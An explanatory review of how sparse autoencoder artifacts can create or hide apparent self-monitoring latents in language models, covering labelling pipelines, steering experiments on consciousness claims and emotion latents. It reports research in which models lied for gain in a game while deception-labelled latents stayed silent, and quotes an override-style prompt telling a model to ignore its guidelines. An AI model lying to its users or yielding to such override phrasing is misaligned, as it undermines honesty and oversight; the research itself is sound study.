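# How Sparse Autoencoder Artifacts Can Create or Hide Signs of Self-Monitoring in Language Models

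## How a sparse autoencoder works and what would count as self-monitoring

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger network into parts that a person can label. They use it mostly on large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT. One SAE can yield thousands to tens of millions of parts, and most have labels for ordinary things, such as Arabic text, citations in scientific papers or the Golden Gate Bridge. A few labels concern the model itself. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) asked Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet how it felt and what it was like to be it, and one of the parts that became active had a label about artificial intelligence becoming self-aware.

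Whether such a part is evidence of self-awareness, or anything like it, depends on how the SAE produced it, how it got its label, and what a network would have to do to count as monitoring itself.

### The residual stream and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from this vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the vector has about 4,000 entries. The values of these entries for a particular text are the model's activations. If one layer computes something that a later layer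 uses, such as the tense of a verb or a signal about the model's own state, that information has to travel through the residual stream.

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had little success in 2022 and 2023 when they tried the obvious way to interpret a network, which is to study one neuron (a single unit inside a layer) at a time. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that no single description fits, because it responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

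The usual explanation is superposition. A network seems to represent each property as a direction in its activation space, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions. The network can therefore store more properties than it has neurons, but each neuron then takes part in many of them.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, computes a much longer vector $f(x)$ with $m$ entries, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from it:

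$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how strongly $x$ matches one pattern, the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the result, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of $f(x)$ is a latent. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in the model's activation space, and the full set of these directions is called the dictionary. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's activity. At the word "Bridge" in a travel article, the sum might contain a large multiple of a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and smaller multiples of directions for tourism and for proper names.

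Many papers call a latent a "feature", but in the stricter sense a feature is a property that the model itself represents, and a latent may or may not capture one.

Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty that grows with the total activity of the latents, which encourages the SAE to use few of them. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Templeton and colleagues also multiply each latent's activity by the length of its decoder column. Without that factor, the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activity and lengthening the column to match.

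Two numbers describe the result. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, so that an SAE which always returned the average would score zero. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. L0 was below 300 in all three, and explained variance was at least 65%. A few hundred active latents out of millions thus accounted for about two thirds of the variation, and possibly more.

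Explained variance is an incomplete measure of an SAE's quality. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the activations of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Allowing more active latents barely changed explained variance but generally improved the predictions. Small differences in reconstruction can evidently have a large effect on later layers.

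The common versions of the method differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero. The L1 version uses the penalty on total activity given above, which also makes active latents systematically too weak. A TopK SAE drops that penalty, keeps the K largest latents on each token, and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, zeroes anything below it, and penalizes the number of active latents directly, so the count can vary from token to token.

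A transcoder predicts the output of a layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately) from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. A transcoder's units therefore describe a step of computation. However, *Gemma Scope* (2024), which documents a large open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports that transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs trained on the MLP's output did.

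These training objectives reward accurate, sparse reconstructions. They don't directly reward meaningful latents, but researchers hope that such reconstructions will use the same units the model uses. This hope often seems justified. When it fails, the literature repeatedly describes the same problems: feature splitting, feature absorption, dead latents, dense latents, reconstruction error, and dictionaries that reflect the text more than the model's computation.

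An older alternative to the SAE is the probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one property from the activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, concede that in large evaluations SAEs did worse than such simple baselines at detecting concepts that researchers had specified in advance. They argue that the strength of SAEs is finding concepts that nobody had specified. Self-monitoring is a plausible target for that kind of search, since it is hard to label examples of an internal state that may not exist.

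### How a latent gets its label

Training doesn't name the directions it produces, and there are too many for people to name by hand, so language models write most of the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe what is now the standard pipeline. They run the model on 10 million tokens of ordinary web text and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they give a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages in which the latent is active, each 32 tokens long with the active tokens marked. The second model then writes a short description of what the passages share. If a latent is active on "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", the description might be "verbs of directional movement, often a return". At their prices, labeling a million latents costs about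 $200.

The label depends on which passages are chosen. Paulo and colleagues obtained clear labels when they used only the strongest examples, but those labels did not cover weaker examples. The labels sometimes became too broad to be informative when they used examples from the whole range of strengths.

A third step scores the label. In the oldest method, simulation, a language model receives the label and predicts how active the latent will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the actual activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an early form, in which GPT-4 wrote the label from five strongly activating fragments and GPT-3.5 simulated the latent on five more, plus five random ones. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, used one model for both steps and computed the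 correlation on the same passages that had produced the label, an easier test. Two methods that need less compute have since become common. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) explains that in detection, the scoring model predicts whether a latent is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, the model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoder latents score higher than SAE latents on both.

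How much a good score is worth is less clear. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 randomly chosen latents of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The pipeline had cut most of the activating passages so that the most active token sat exactly in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token had a mark reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that had actually used the labels. (Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code. With the marks on non-activating passages placed at random, the rule still scored 0.880.)

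This doesn't show that the language models were using the trick, and they rarely followed the middle token in the few items where it disagreed with the right answer. The labels also carry information. On passages without the cue, one scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. But a high score by itself is weak evidence, and Chen would count it only where it beats the score of every rule that ignores the label.

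In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that language models both write and grade the labels, with no correct answers to compare them with. They propose having several models write labels independently, treating agreement as a sign of reliability, and sending doubtful cases to a person. They recognize that agreement may only reflect a shared bias. That worry seems especially relevant to self-related latents, those whose labels mention the model, AI systems or first-person mental life. Every candidate labeller has learned from the same human writing about conscious machines, so several could easily settle on the same dramatic reading. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) instead use an AI agent that proposes competing labels and writes new prompts to test them, which could expose bad labels.

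A more basic limit is that the labeller works from passages of text and a record of where the latent was active, so its labels describe correlations with the input, as Paulo and colleagues acknowledge. They found one latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the passages that activate it fit no simple description. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual latents, each in many contexts, and compared the effects on the model's output. Few latents had a consistent effect, and some with clear labels had weak or unexpected effects.

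If a latent tracks something about the network itself, such as whether an attempt to recall a fact has succeeded, the labeller sees only the passages on which recall tends to fail, not the attempt itself. Those passages may be full of minor athletes and small villages, so "obscure names" would be a sensible label. A signal that builds up over a long conversation would be even harder to label correctly, because 32 tokens are too few to show it.

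### Three things a self-related label can name

Consider a latent with the label "AI self-awareness". The label fits at least three quite different objects.

The latent could represent text about AI minds. Training data contains many novels, films and newspaper columns about machines that become conscious, and a model that predicts such text well needs some representation of the theme. Such a latent would be active on a film synopsis regardless of who was speaking, just as a latent for the Byzantine Empire is active on a history textbook.

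Or it could represent that the current speaker is an AI. A chatbot has to keep track of whose turn it is and what sort of character is talking. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responds to dialogue and to the idea of an assistant, and that was active on a wide range of prompts in chatbot format. When they forced it to a strongly negative value and asked Claude who it was, the model replied that it was a person. The latent clearly affects how the model describes its identity. But a novelist also keeps track of who is speaking in a scene, and knowing that the speaker is an AI requires no information about what is happening inside the network at that moment.

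The remaining possibility, and the only one that counts as self-monitoring, is a mechanism that tracks the network's own states. Every latent depends on the network's internal state in a trivial sense, because it is computed from activations, but a latent for Paris still represents Paris. A monitoring latent carries information about the state itself, for example that recall has failed or that two candidate answers conflict, and it does so across many otherwise unrelated subjects. Later computation must also use that information. A probe can often extract a quantity from a network's activations even though the network never uses it, and such a quantity does not count as self-monitoring.

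We can't tell from text alone which of the three a latent is. A conversation in which someone asks a chatbot about its feelings has an AI speaker and words about AI minds, and it might also engage a monitoring mechanism if there is one. Templeton and colleagues wrote that activity in latents related to consciousness or self-awareness does not imply that the model has these qualities. They suggested that the model may use latents for emotion when it tells someone that it has no emotions.

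### Criteria for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2026), gives the clearest published standard for the third possibility. Under this standard, a model shows introspective awareness if it can describe some aspect of its internal state while meeting four criteria.

- Accuracy: the description is true. Models often fail here, as when they claim knowledge they don't have.
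- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the causal path runs inside the network. A model that reads back its own odd answers and concludes that someone has tampered with it has made an inference from text, as any reader could.
- Metacognitive representation: the network first registers the fact that it is in the state, and the description derives from that.

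The last criterion is the hardest to grasp. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it is inclined to say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The model answers, "I am thinking about love." The answer is accurate and grounded, but the model may have begun a stock sentence and completed it with the word it was already inclined to say. It would not have needed to represent that it was having a thought about love before it produced that word.

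A clearer example of what doesn't count as self-monitoring is a chatbot describing itself as a transformer-based language model. The description is true, but the model learned to give it in training and does so without inspecting its own architecture.

Lindsey's experiments with injected concepts do well on all four criteria. Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that a thought might be artificially inserted, added a vector for text in capital letters to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. The model reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Across a wider set of concepts, this worked about 20% of the time under the best settings, and in 100 trials without an injection the model never reported one. Lindsey regards the evidence on the fourth criterion as indirect. A model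 must apparently represent more than the concept itself to answer "yes" when asked whether anything unusual is present, but the experiments did not locate that representation.

These criteria apply to what a model says, though Lindsey allows that introspection could occur without any report. They extend fairly naturally to latents. First, a candidate latent's activity should match the state it supposedly tracks. Second, it should change when an experimenter changes that state without changing the text. Third, the change should not depend on words the model has already written. Fourth, the latent should represent the network's own condition, not just the content the network is processing. Even a high-scoring label is not evidence that a latent meets the second or fourth criterion.

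### Why consciousness researchers care

Higher-order theories of consciousness hold that a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. Seeing a red apple, for example, is a first-order state. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarizes one version, higher-order thought theory, as the claim that this state is conscious if and only if the system also represents that it is now seeing a red apple. Lindsey notes that the fourth criterion describes what philosophers have called a higher-order thought. Some related computational theories more specifically require a monitor that distinguishes reliable perceptual signals from noise and passes the result to the processes that form beliefs and make decisions.

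Critics of the theory object that if the higher-order thought must itself be conscious, it needs a further thought about it, and so on without end. If it can be unconscious, it is puzzling how it could make another state conscious. Rival theories of consciousness don't treat monitoring as central.

Assessing AI systems does not require resolving any of this first. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) proposes deriving indicators from theories of this kind and using them to adjust one's estimate of the probability that a given system is conscious. A self-monitoring mechanism in a language model would be one such indicator. How much it should change someone's estimate depends on how much credence they give to higher-order theories and on whether the model actually has the mechanism.

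### Two kinds of error

An investigator who relies on an SAE can make two kinds of error about whether a network monitors itself. The first is a spurious self-monitoring feature, a latent that looks like evidence of monitoring when the network has no corresponding mechanism. The simplest case is the "AI self-awareness" latent that responds to science fiction, and subtler cases arise when the SAE creates a unit that the model doesn't use. The second is a missed mechanism, where the network does monitor some state of its own but the dictionary has no latent for it, splits it across many latents, or represents it with a latent whose label describes something else.

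A spurious feature is easier to catch than a missed mechanism, because a skeptic can run experiments on the feature but has nothing specific to test in the other case. For example, someone who searches the labels for "self" and "aware" will find the latent for films about robots but miss the relevant one for obscure names.

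## Self-related features that researchers have reported

Researchers first noticed most of the self-related latents in the literature because of their labels. They asked a model about itself, or searched a dictionary for a topic such as deception, and read the labels of the latents that turned up. The known-entity latents described below are an exception, because researchers started with the questions a model could and couldn't answer and then looked for latents that matched.

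### Asking Claude 3 Sonnet about itself

When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet about itself, the most active latents had labels about robots, destructive AI, consciousness, moral agency, emotions, entrapment, and ghosts or spirits. One latent responded to people insincerely saying they are fine when asked how they are.

Patterns in the training text could explain the features in this list without any inner life. People often answer "How are you?" with a polite "fine" that isn't quite sincere, and a model that predicts text well should represent that pattern whoever is speaking. Ghosts are a familiar example of a mind without a body, and much fiction about AI concerns machines that want to escape confinement. Templeton and colleagues noted that Claude's representation of its assistant character drew on common tropes about AI and was heavily anthropomorphized.

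The method probably also favors such tropes. Templeton and colleagues found that a rarer concept generally needs a larger dictionary before it gets its own latent. Stories about machines waking up are common, while a signal about the network's own condition might matter on only a few tokens in a million.

We learn a little more from steering, which means adding or removing a direction while the model runs. When the assistant latent was suppressed, Claude claimed to be a person. This looks more like a change of character, and it was evidently not an accurate report of the network's condition.

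Templeton and colleagues are as cautious about latents for deception as about those for consciousness. They point out that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying differ. They also acknowledge having no rigorous way to check whether their latents faithfully capture the model's computations.

### Known and unknown entities

The best early candidate for a self-monitoring latent has a much less dramatic subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 models the names of players, films, songs and cities, and asked for facts about each one. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then scored each latent $j$ by how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones:

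$$s_j = P(f_j > 0 \mid \text{known}) - P(f_j > 0 \mid \text{unknown})$$

The researchers reversed the subtraction to find latents for unknown names. They ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four types of entity, because a latent that activated only for famous athletes would score high on players and low on films. A few latents in the middle layers scored high on all four types.

When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity latent's direction, the chat version of the model refused to answer questions about people and films whose details it could normally recall. When they added the known-entity direction, it invented facts about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The SAEs were trained on the base model, so Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training reused an existing mechanism. In what they describe as an initial exploration, they also traced part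 of the effect to later attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Adding the directions disrupted heads that normally move facts about an entity to the end of the question.

These latents are much better evidence than a label about self-awareness because they generalize across unrelated subjects and the model uses them in later computation. The definition of "known" also depends on the model's own performance, so in principle the latents track something about the model as well as the world.

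The main doubt about these latents is whether they track knowledge or only familiarity. Famous names are usually the ones a model has facts about, so a latent that only detected names common in text would pass most of the same tests. Separating the two would require familiar names about which the model has no facts, or rare names about which it knows a good deal. A familiarity signal might still count as a weak form of monitoring, since it depends on what the network has stored, but it would not represent whether recall has succeeded or failed.

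Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for the same pattern in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model that Alibaba trained for reasoning. Each detector was scored by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen known entity above a randomly chosen unknown one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The best single SAE latent reached 0.814, a difference-of-means probe 0.859, and a logistic regression probe 0.887. The 95% intervals for the latent (0.731 to 0.898) and the logistic probe (0.823 to 0.941) overlap substantially, and Vicentino treats the three detectors as statistically indistinguishable. The signal is therefore present in a second model family, but finding it did not require an SAE.

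Steering the single latent did not improve refusal calibration, which means declining to answer when the model lacks the facts and answering when it has them. Calibration is a harder target than the one Ferrando and colleagues chose, because a direction that makes refusals more common everywhere would pass their test without improving calibration. The two results therefore don't really conflict, but they make it less likely that the latent alone controls a well-tuned check on the model's knowledge.

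Vicentino then removed 200 latents at once, about 0.3% of the dictionary. This had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than removing 200 random latents. By Claude's grading, wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to zero. The intervention had made the model invent things. The 8% is surprisingly low for entities that count as known, so the label may not mean much in this setup. Beating a random control shows that the chosen latents matter for something, but not that they do what the investigator had in mind.

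### Deception latents and claims of consciousness

The best-known experiment on latents and claims of consciousness is in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025). The researchers first told seven commercial models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to focus on their own focus and keep feeding their output back into their input, in prompts that did not mention consciousness. They then asked each model what, if anything, its direct subjective experience was. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported an experience in 66% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96%, and the other five models in every trial.

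The comparison runs began with a request to write about the history of Rome, a request for ideas about consciousness, or no preparation. Six of the models almost never reported an experience in these conditions. The exception was Claude 4 Opus, which did so in 82% of trials after the Rome task and in all trials with no preparation.

This left open whether the models were sincere, in whatever sense applies, or were playing a part. Outsiders can't steer the commercial models, so Berg and colleagues turned to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, for which the interpretability company Goodfire had trained an SAE. They chose latents with labels about deception or roleplay and steered the model with them. In its simplest form, this means replacing each activation $h$ with

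$$h' = h + c\,d$$

where $d$ is the latent's decoder direction and $c$ sets the strength. A negative $c$ suppresses the latent and a positive one amplifies it. After the focus prompt, they asked the model whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment and told it to answer honestly.

Berg and colleagues also published data for each of six latents, with ten runs at each strength. The table gives the share of runs in which the model said it was conscious.

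| Latent's label | Suppressed (−0.6) | Unsteered | Amplified (+0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters pretending or feigning behavior | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Maintaining deception or cover stories | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| The assistant actively roleplaying a character | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Tactical deception and misdirection | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Maintaining roleplay by concealing artificial nature | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

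In the main test, the researchers picked two to four of the latents at random for each trial and steered them together. The model claimed consciousness in 96% of 50 trials under suppression and in 16% of 50 under amplification. Without steering, it did so 30% of the time, so suppression moved it far from its usual answer, while amplification mostly made its usual denial more frequent.

Berg and colleagues argue that if the model were roleplaying when it claimed to be conscious, amplifying its roleplay latents should have produced more of these claims. Amplification produced fewer, and they write that this result, taken at face value, implies that the model may be roleplaying when it denies experience.

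They don't conclude that the model is conscious. They allow that models might imitate human descriptions of experience without internally representing the imitation as a performance, and that suppression might partly undo the training that taught the model to deny consciousness.

#### What the controls rule out

Berg and colleagues tried the same steering after the three comparison prompts, with 20 trials per condition. The model never reported an experience, whether they suppressed the latents or amplified them. They also tested requests for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content, to see whether suppression simply switched off safety training. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score under suppression was no higher than 1.35 in any category. Amplification raised the toxicity score from 1.00 to 2.05 and had smaller effects or none in the other categories. So suppression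 did not generally make the model do what its safety training forbids, which counts against the simplest version of the safety-training explanation.

The comparison prompts provide limited evidence, because steering can greatly raise the odds of a "yes" without visibly changing an answer that was nearly certain. Going from 30% to 96% multiplies those odds by 56. If the unsteered model would claim an experience once in 10,000 runs after the comparison prompts, the same multiplier would raise the rate to about 0.6%, and 60 trials would probably contain no such claim. The zero counts do show that steering didn't make the model affirm everything, but it could still have made "yes" more likely in general, with a visible effect only where the answer was already in doubt.

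A run with random latents, or with latents on unrelated topics, would be more informative, but the paper and its appendix don't report one. They also don't explain how the researchers selected the deception and roleplay latents from the dictionary.

In *Does Learning Require Feeling?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz asked Berg about evidence that this kind of steering makes models say "yes" more often in general. Berg called this "a real confound" but said the work had used "all sorts of other features as controls". The paper's controls vary the prompt and topic but all use the same deception and roleplay latents.

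Berg also described unpublished follow-up work in which the confound did appear. After the researchers fine-tuned models to detect changes to their own processing, the models began answering "yes" to everything. Replacing "yes" and "no" with meaningless strings reduced the effect on consciousness claims but did not remove it. Because that experiment used fine-tuning, it doesn't show how much of the original steering result would remain after the same replacement.

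#### Whether the latents track honesty

The best evidence that suppressing the latents makes the model more honest comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44 when Berg and colleagues suppressed the latents and 0.20 when they amplified them. The suppressed model did better in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare. This is also reasonable evidence against the idea that suppression just makes the model agree more, since agreeing with a popular misconception lowers the score.

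However, the paper gives no TruthfulQA score for the unsteered model, so suppression may have made the model more truthful than usual, or amplification may have made it less truthful. TruthfulQA also measures whether answers are correct, which is not quite the same as honesty. A model that repeats a myth about knuckle cracking may be reproducing what people say without representing a better answer internally.

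The sizes of the individual effects also don't fit an explanation based on honesty especially well. The latent with the label most directly about dishonesty, "acts of deception and dishonesty", had the weakest effect at full suppression, while the two with the strongest effects both concerned the model playing a role. Ten runs per cell provide only weak evidence, but the pattern suggests that these latents affect which character the model adopts more than whether it tells the truth.

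If the assistant that denies having feelings is itself a role, weakening the latents for roleplay might also weaken the assistant. The model would then fall back on more typical first-person text. Most of that text is by people, who say "yes" when asked whether they are conscious. This would also explain why Claude, without its assistant latent, called itself a person.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives further evidence for this explanation, from a small version of the open model OLMo 2. When the researchers asked the model to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 cases, with walks by the river and jogs through the park. Its answers about consciousness were also easy to change. It denied being conscious 23 times out of 25 when asked "Are you conscious?", but it said "yes" 9 times when asked for a single word without hedging, and 19 times when told to ignore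 its guidelines and answer plainly.

No one altered the model's activations in these tests. If a formatting instruction can reverse a third of the verdicts, a strong intervention on the residual stream could reverse many more without acting on anything that could properly be called honesty.

Berg and colleagues mention among their limitations that a model that has absorbed human self-description may continue it without representing the result as a performance. *Who Put the I in AI?* argues that this is the correct explanation. If so, the deception latents would have nothing to respond to, and a claim of consciousness that persists when they are suppressed would not be evidence for or against the claim. This seems right as an objection to the roleplay argument, but it is less clear that it explains why suppression should increase the claims. Explaining the increase requires something like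 a weakening of the assistant character.

Context matters in other models too. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) examined denial of consciousness in 115 models over several turns of conversation. Among models that denied it in the first turn, 62.8% denied it again in the third turn if the second prompt was about something else, and 52.1% did if the second prompt concerned consciousness. The consciousness prompt went with fewer denials, much as the focus prompt did for Berg and colleagues, though one might have expected the topic to trigger the trained denial.

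### When a label misdescribes the direction

Interpreting the Llama result requires assuming that the labels "deception" and "roleplay" describe well what the steered directions do. This is a substantial assumption because such labels describe the inputs that activate a feature, while steering changes the model's outputs.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested models in a game in which they could gain by lying. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the latents labeled as relating to deception and lying did not activate during obvious lies. These latents may respond to text about deception, such as the plot of a spy novel, but not to the model's own lies. Berg and colleagues steered a different model, but language models wrote the latent labels in both cases.

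Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, offer a more direct comparison because they also steered Llama 3.3 70B. They chose latents to amplify manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic traits in two ways. First, they searched the latents' labels for words such as "narcissistic". Second, they had the model answer 140 questionnaire items both as a dark character and as a kind one, and took the latents whose activations differed most between the answers. The two methods selected no latents in common.

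Steering with either set of latents changed how the model described itself. On a standard personality questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, the latents from the label search raised the score from 2.56 to 2.96, and the other set raised it to 3.31. But when the model chose how to act in fictional situations, the label-search latents had no measurable effect (1.38 without steering, 1.33 with it), while the other set raised the score to 2.15.

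The behavioral test still relied on questionnaire ratings, with 12 items and five trials per condition, so the contrast between what the model says and what it does is less sharp than it sounds. But the gap is worrying, because someone who picks latents by their labels can change a model's account of itself while leaving much else unchanged.

#### Steering grids

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show how a latent's label can be wrong even when it passes the usual check, which is to steer that latent at one typical strength and see whether the output fits the label. They recommend instead a grid of tests that covers many strengths and compares steering the latent alone, several latents together, and random directions.

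One of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's examples is a latent labeled "AI self-disclaimer" in Alibaba's small model Qwen3-1.7B. It was active on sentences in which the model says it has no personal thoughts or emotions. If the latent controlled disclaimers, strengthening it should produce more of them, or at least not fewer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and counted how many of 96 answers at each strength contained a disclaimer.

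| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Turning the latent labeled for disclaimers either up or down made disclaimers rarer. At +500, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher, with statements that it was deep in introspection and pondered the nature of thought. An investigator who saw only this output could easily have concluded that suppressing the disclaimers had revealed a hidden inner life, although the output came from turning the disclaimer latent up.

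Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen acknowledge a flaw in their example. The pushes are very large relative to the average activation in that layer, which has a length of about 1,577. Much of the text at +500 was repetitive, and only 12 of the 96 answers met their criteria for intact text, compared with 89 without steering. The usual checks for broken output had detected no problem.

A latent in Gemma 2 2B, whose label also mentioned AI disclaimers, gave a cleaner result. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text stayed about as varied as normal. Such coherent switches may be uncommon. A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen latents found no others, partly because the text usually became incoherent before a switch appeared.

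Berg and colleagues tested 13 steering strengths, which was more careful than the usual check, and found that the model generally claimed to be conscious less often as the strength increased. But they recorded only whether it made that claim, so their results don't measure changes in its writing style. Their sample answers suggest that the style did change. Suppressing the features produced clipped lines such as "Yes. I am here. Now.", while amplifying them produced long, mechanical denials. In one denial, the model added that it was denying awareness because it had been trained to.

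Steering several latents together can also produce effects that none of them produces alone. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen latents, labeled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at moderate strength left recipes and car-repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three turned some of these into templates full of meaningless codes. The codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers steered equally hard in random directions. Suppressing five other sets of three latents produced no codes in 360 answers. This kind of damage was therefore specific to those three latents, although their labels give no reason to expect it.

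Steering in random directions at that strength also did damage, reducing the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. A random control for the consciousness experiment would therefore have to match its steering strength, and researchers would have to read the answers as well as count them.

#### How fragile steering is

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the main demonstrations of *Scaling Monosemanticity* with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They reproduced basic extraction and steering, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context. They also found it hard to tell latents with similar themes apart. The title refers to a coffee latent that was active on coffins.

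Ronge and colleagues also explain that this matters for the method as a whole, because researchers rely on steering to confirm that the automatic labels are right, and steering can't confirm them very well if it gives different results in different settings. Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude and had to assume that different models learn broadly similar features, so their results don't directly refute anything in the original paper. The results do make it risky to generalize from a few latents in one layer, and the deception experiment steered six latents from a single SAE.

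McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied cases in which steering pushes Llama 3.3 70B off topic and the model interrupts itself to start again. They found 26 latents associated with this behavior by comparing answers that matched their questions with answers that didn't. Setting these latents to zero reduced restarts by 25%, and setting random latents to zero did not reduce them.

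The researchers originally called these latents "off-topic detectors", which sounds like self-monitoring. They dropped the name after comments from reviewers. The automatic labels were unreliable, and roughly half of the latents were *more* active when the answer was on topic. The causal result still held, but the researchers interpreted it more modestly.

So far, the Llama experiment shows that certain directions strongly affect whether the model claims to be conscious after one kind of prompt. A change in character explains this at least as well as a change in honesty does, and it also fits the results from Claude and OLMo. Neither explanation requires the model to have used information about its own state before answering.

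### Emotion latents in Anthropic's system cards

Developers have also begun to use SAEs in formal assessments of their models. Anthropic publishes a report called a system card on each major model's abilities and risks, and the 2026 cards have substantial sections on the model's welfare.

The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes what Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". During training, the model sometimes worked out one answer and then kept writing a different one, with increasingly agitated comments. In the published example, it calculated that the answer was 24, repeatedly wrote 48, and eventually declared that a demon had possessed it. Training had rewarded the model for writing 48 because the training data had the wrong answer for that problem. Anthropic found that latents labeled as emotions such as panic and frustration were active during episodes like this. It presents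 them as suggestive of internal representations of emotion, which is a weaker claim than that the model felt anything.

Answer thrashing is a more promising place to look for self-monitoring than a conversation about feelings. Nobody had asked the model how it felt, two processes in the network were in conflict, and a mechanism that registered such conflicts would be useful.

But once the model has written that a demon has possessed it, the emotional words should activate a latent for panic, just as they would in a horror story. The latent would be stronger evidence of self-monitoring if it became active before the first agitated word, or when the model detected the conflict and corrected itself in calm language. Even then, "panic" might be the labeller's word for something simpler, such as two incompatible answers with similar support.

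Anthropic has since used another method that avoids automatic labels. In its 2026 research on emotion concepts, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters with a particular emotion, then averaged the activations on those stories to get a direction for that emotion. This method doesn't need an SAE, and the researchers know which stories produced each direction. However, a direction built from stories about characters primarily represents the characters' emotions. It may also apply to the model's own state, but that needs separate evidence.

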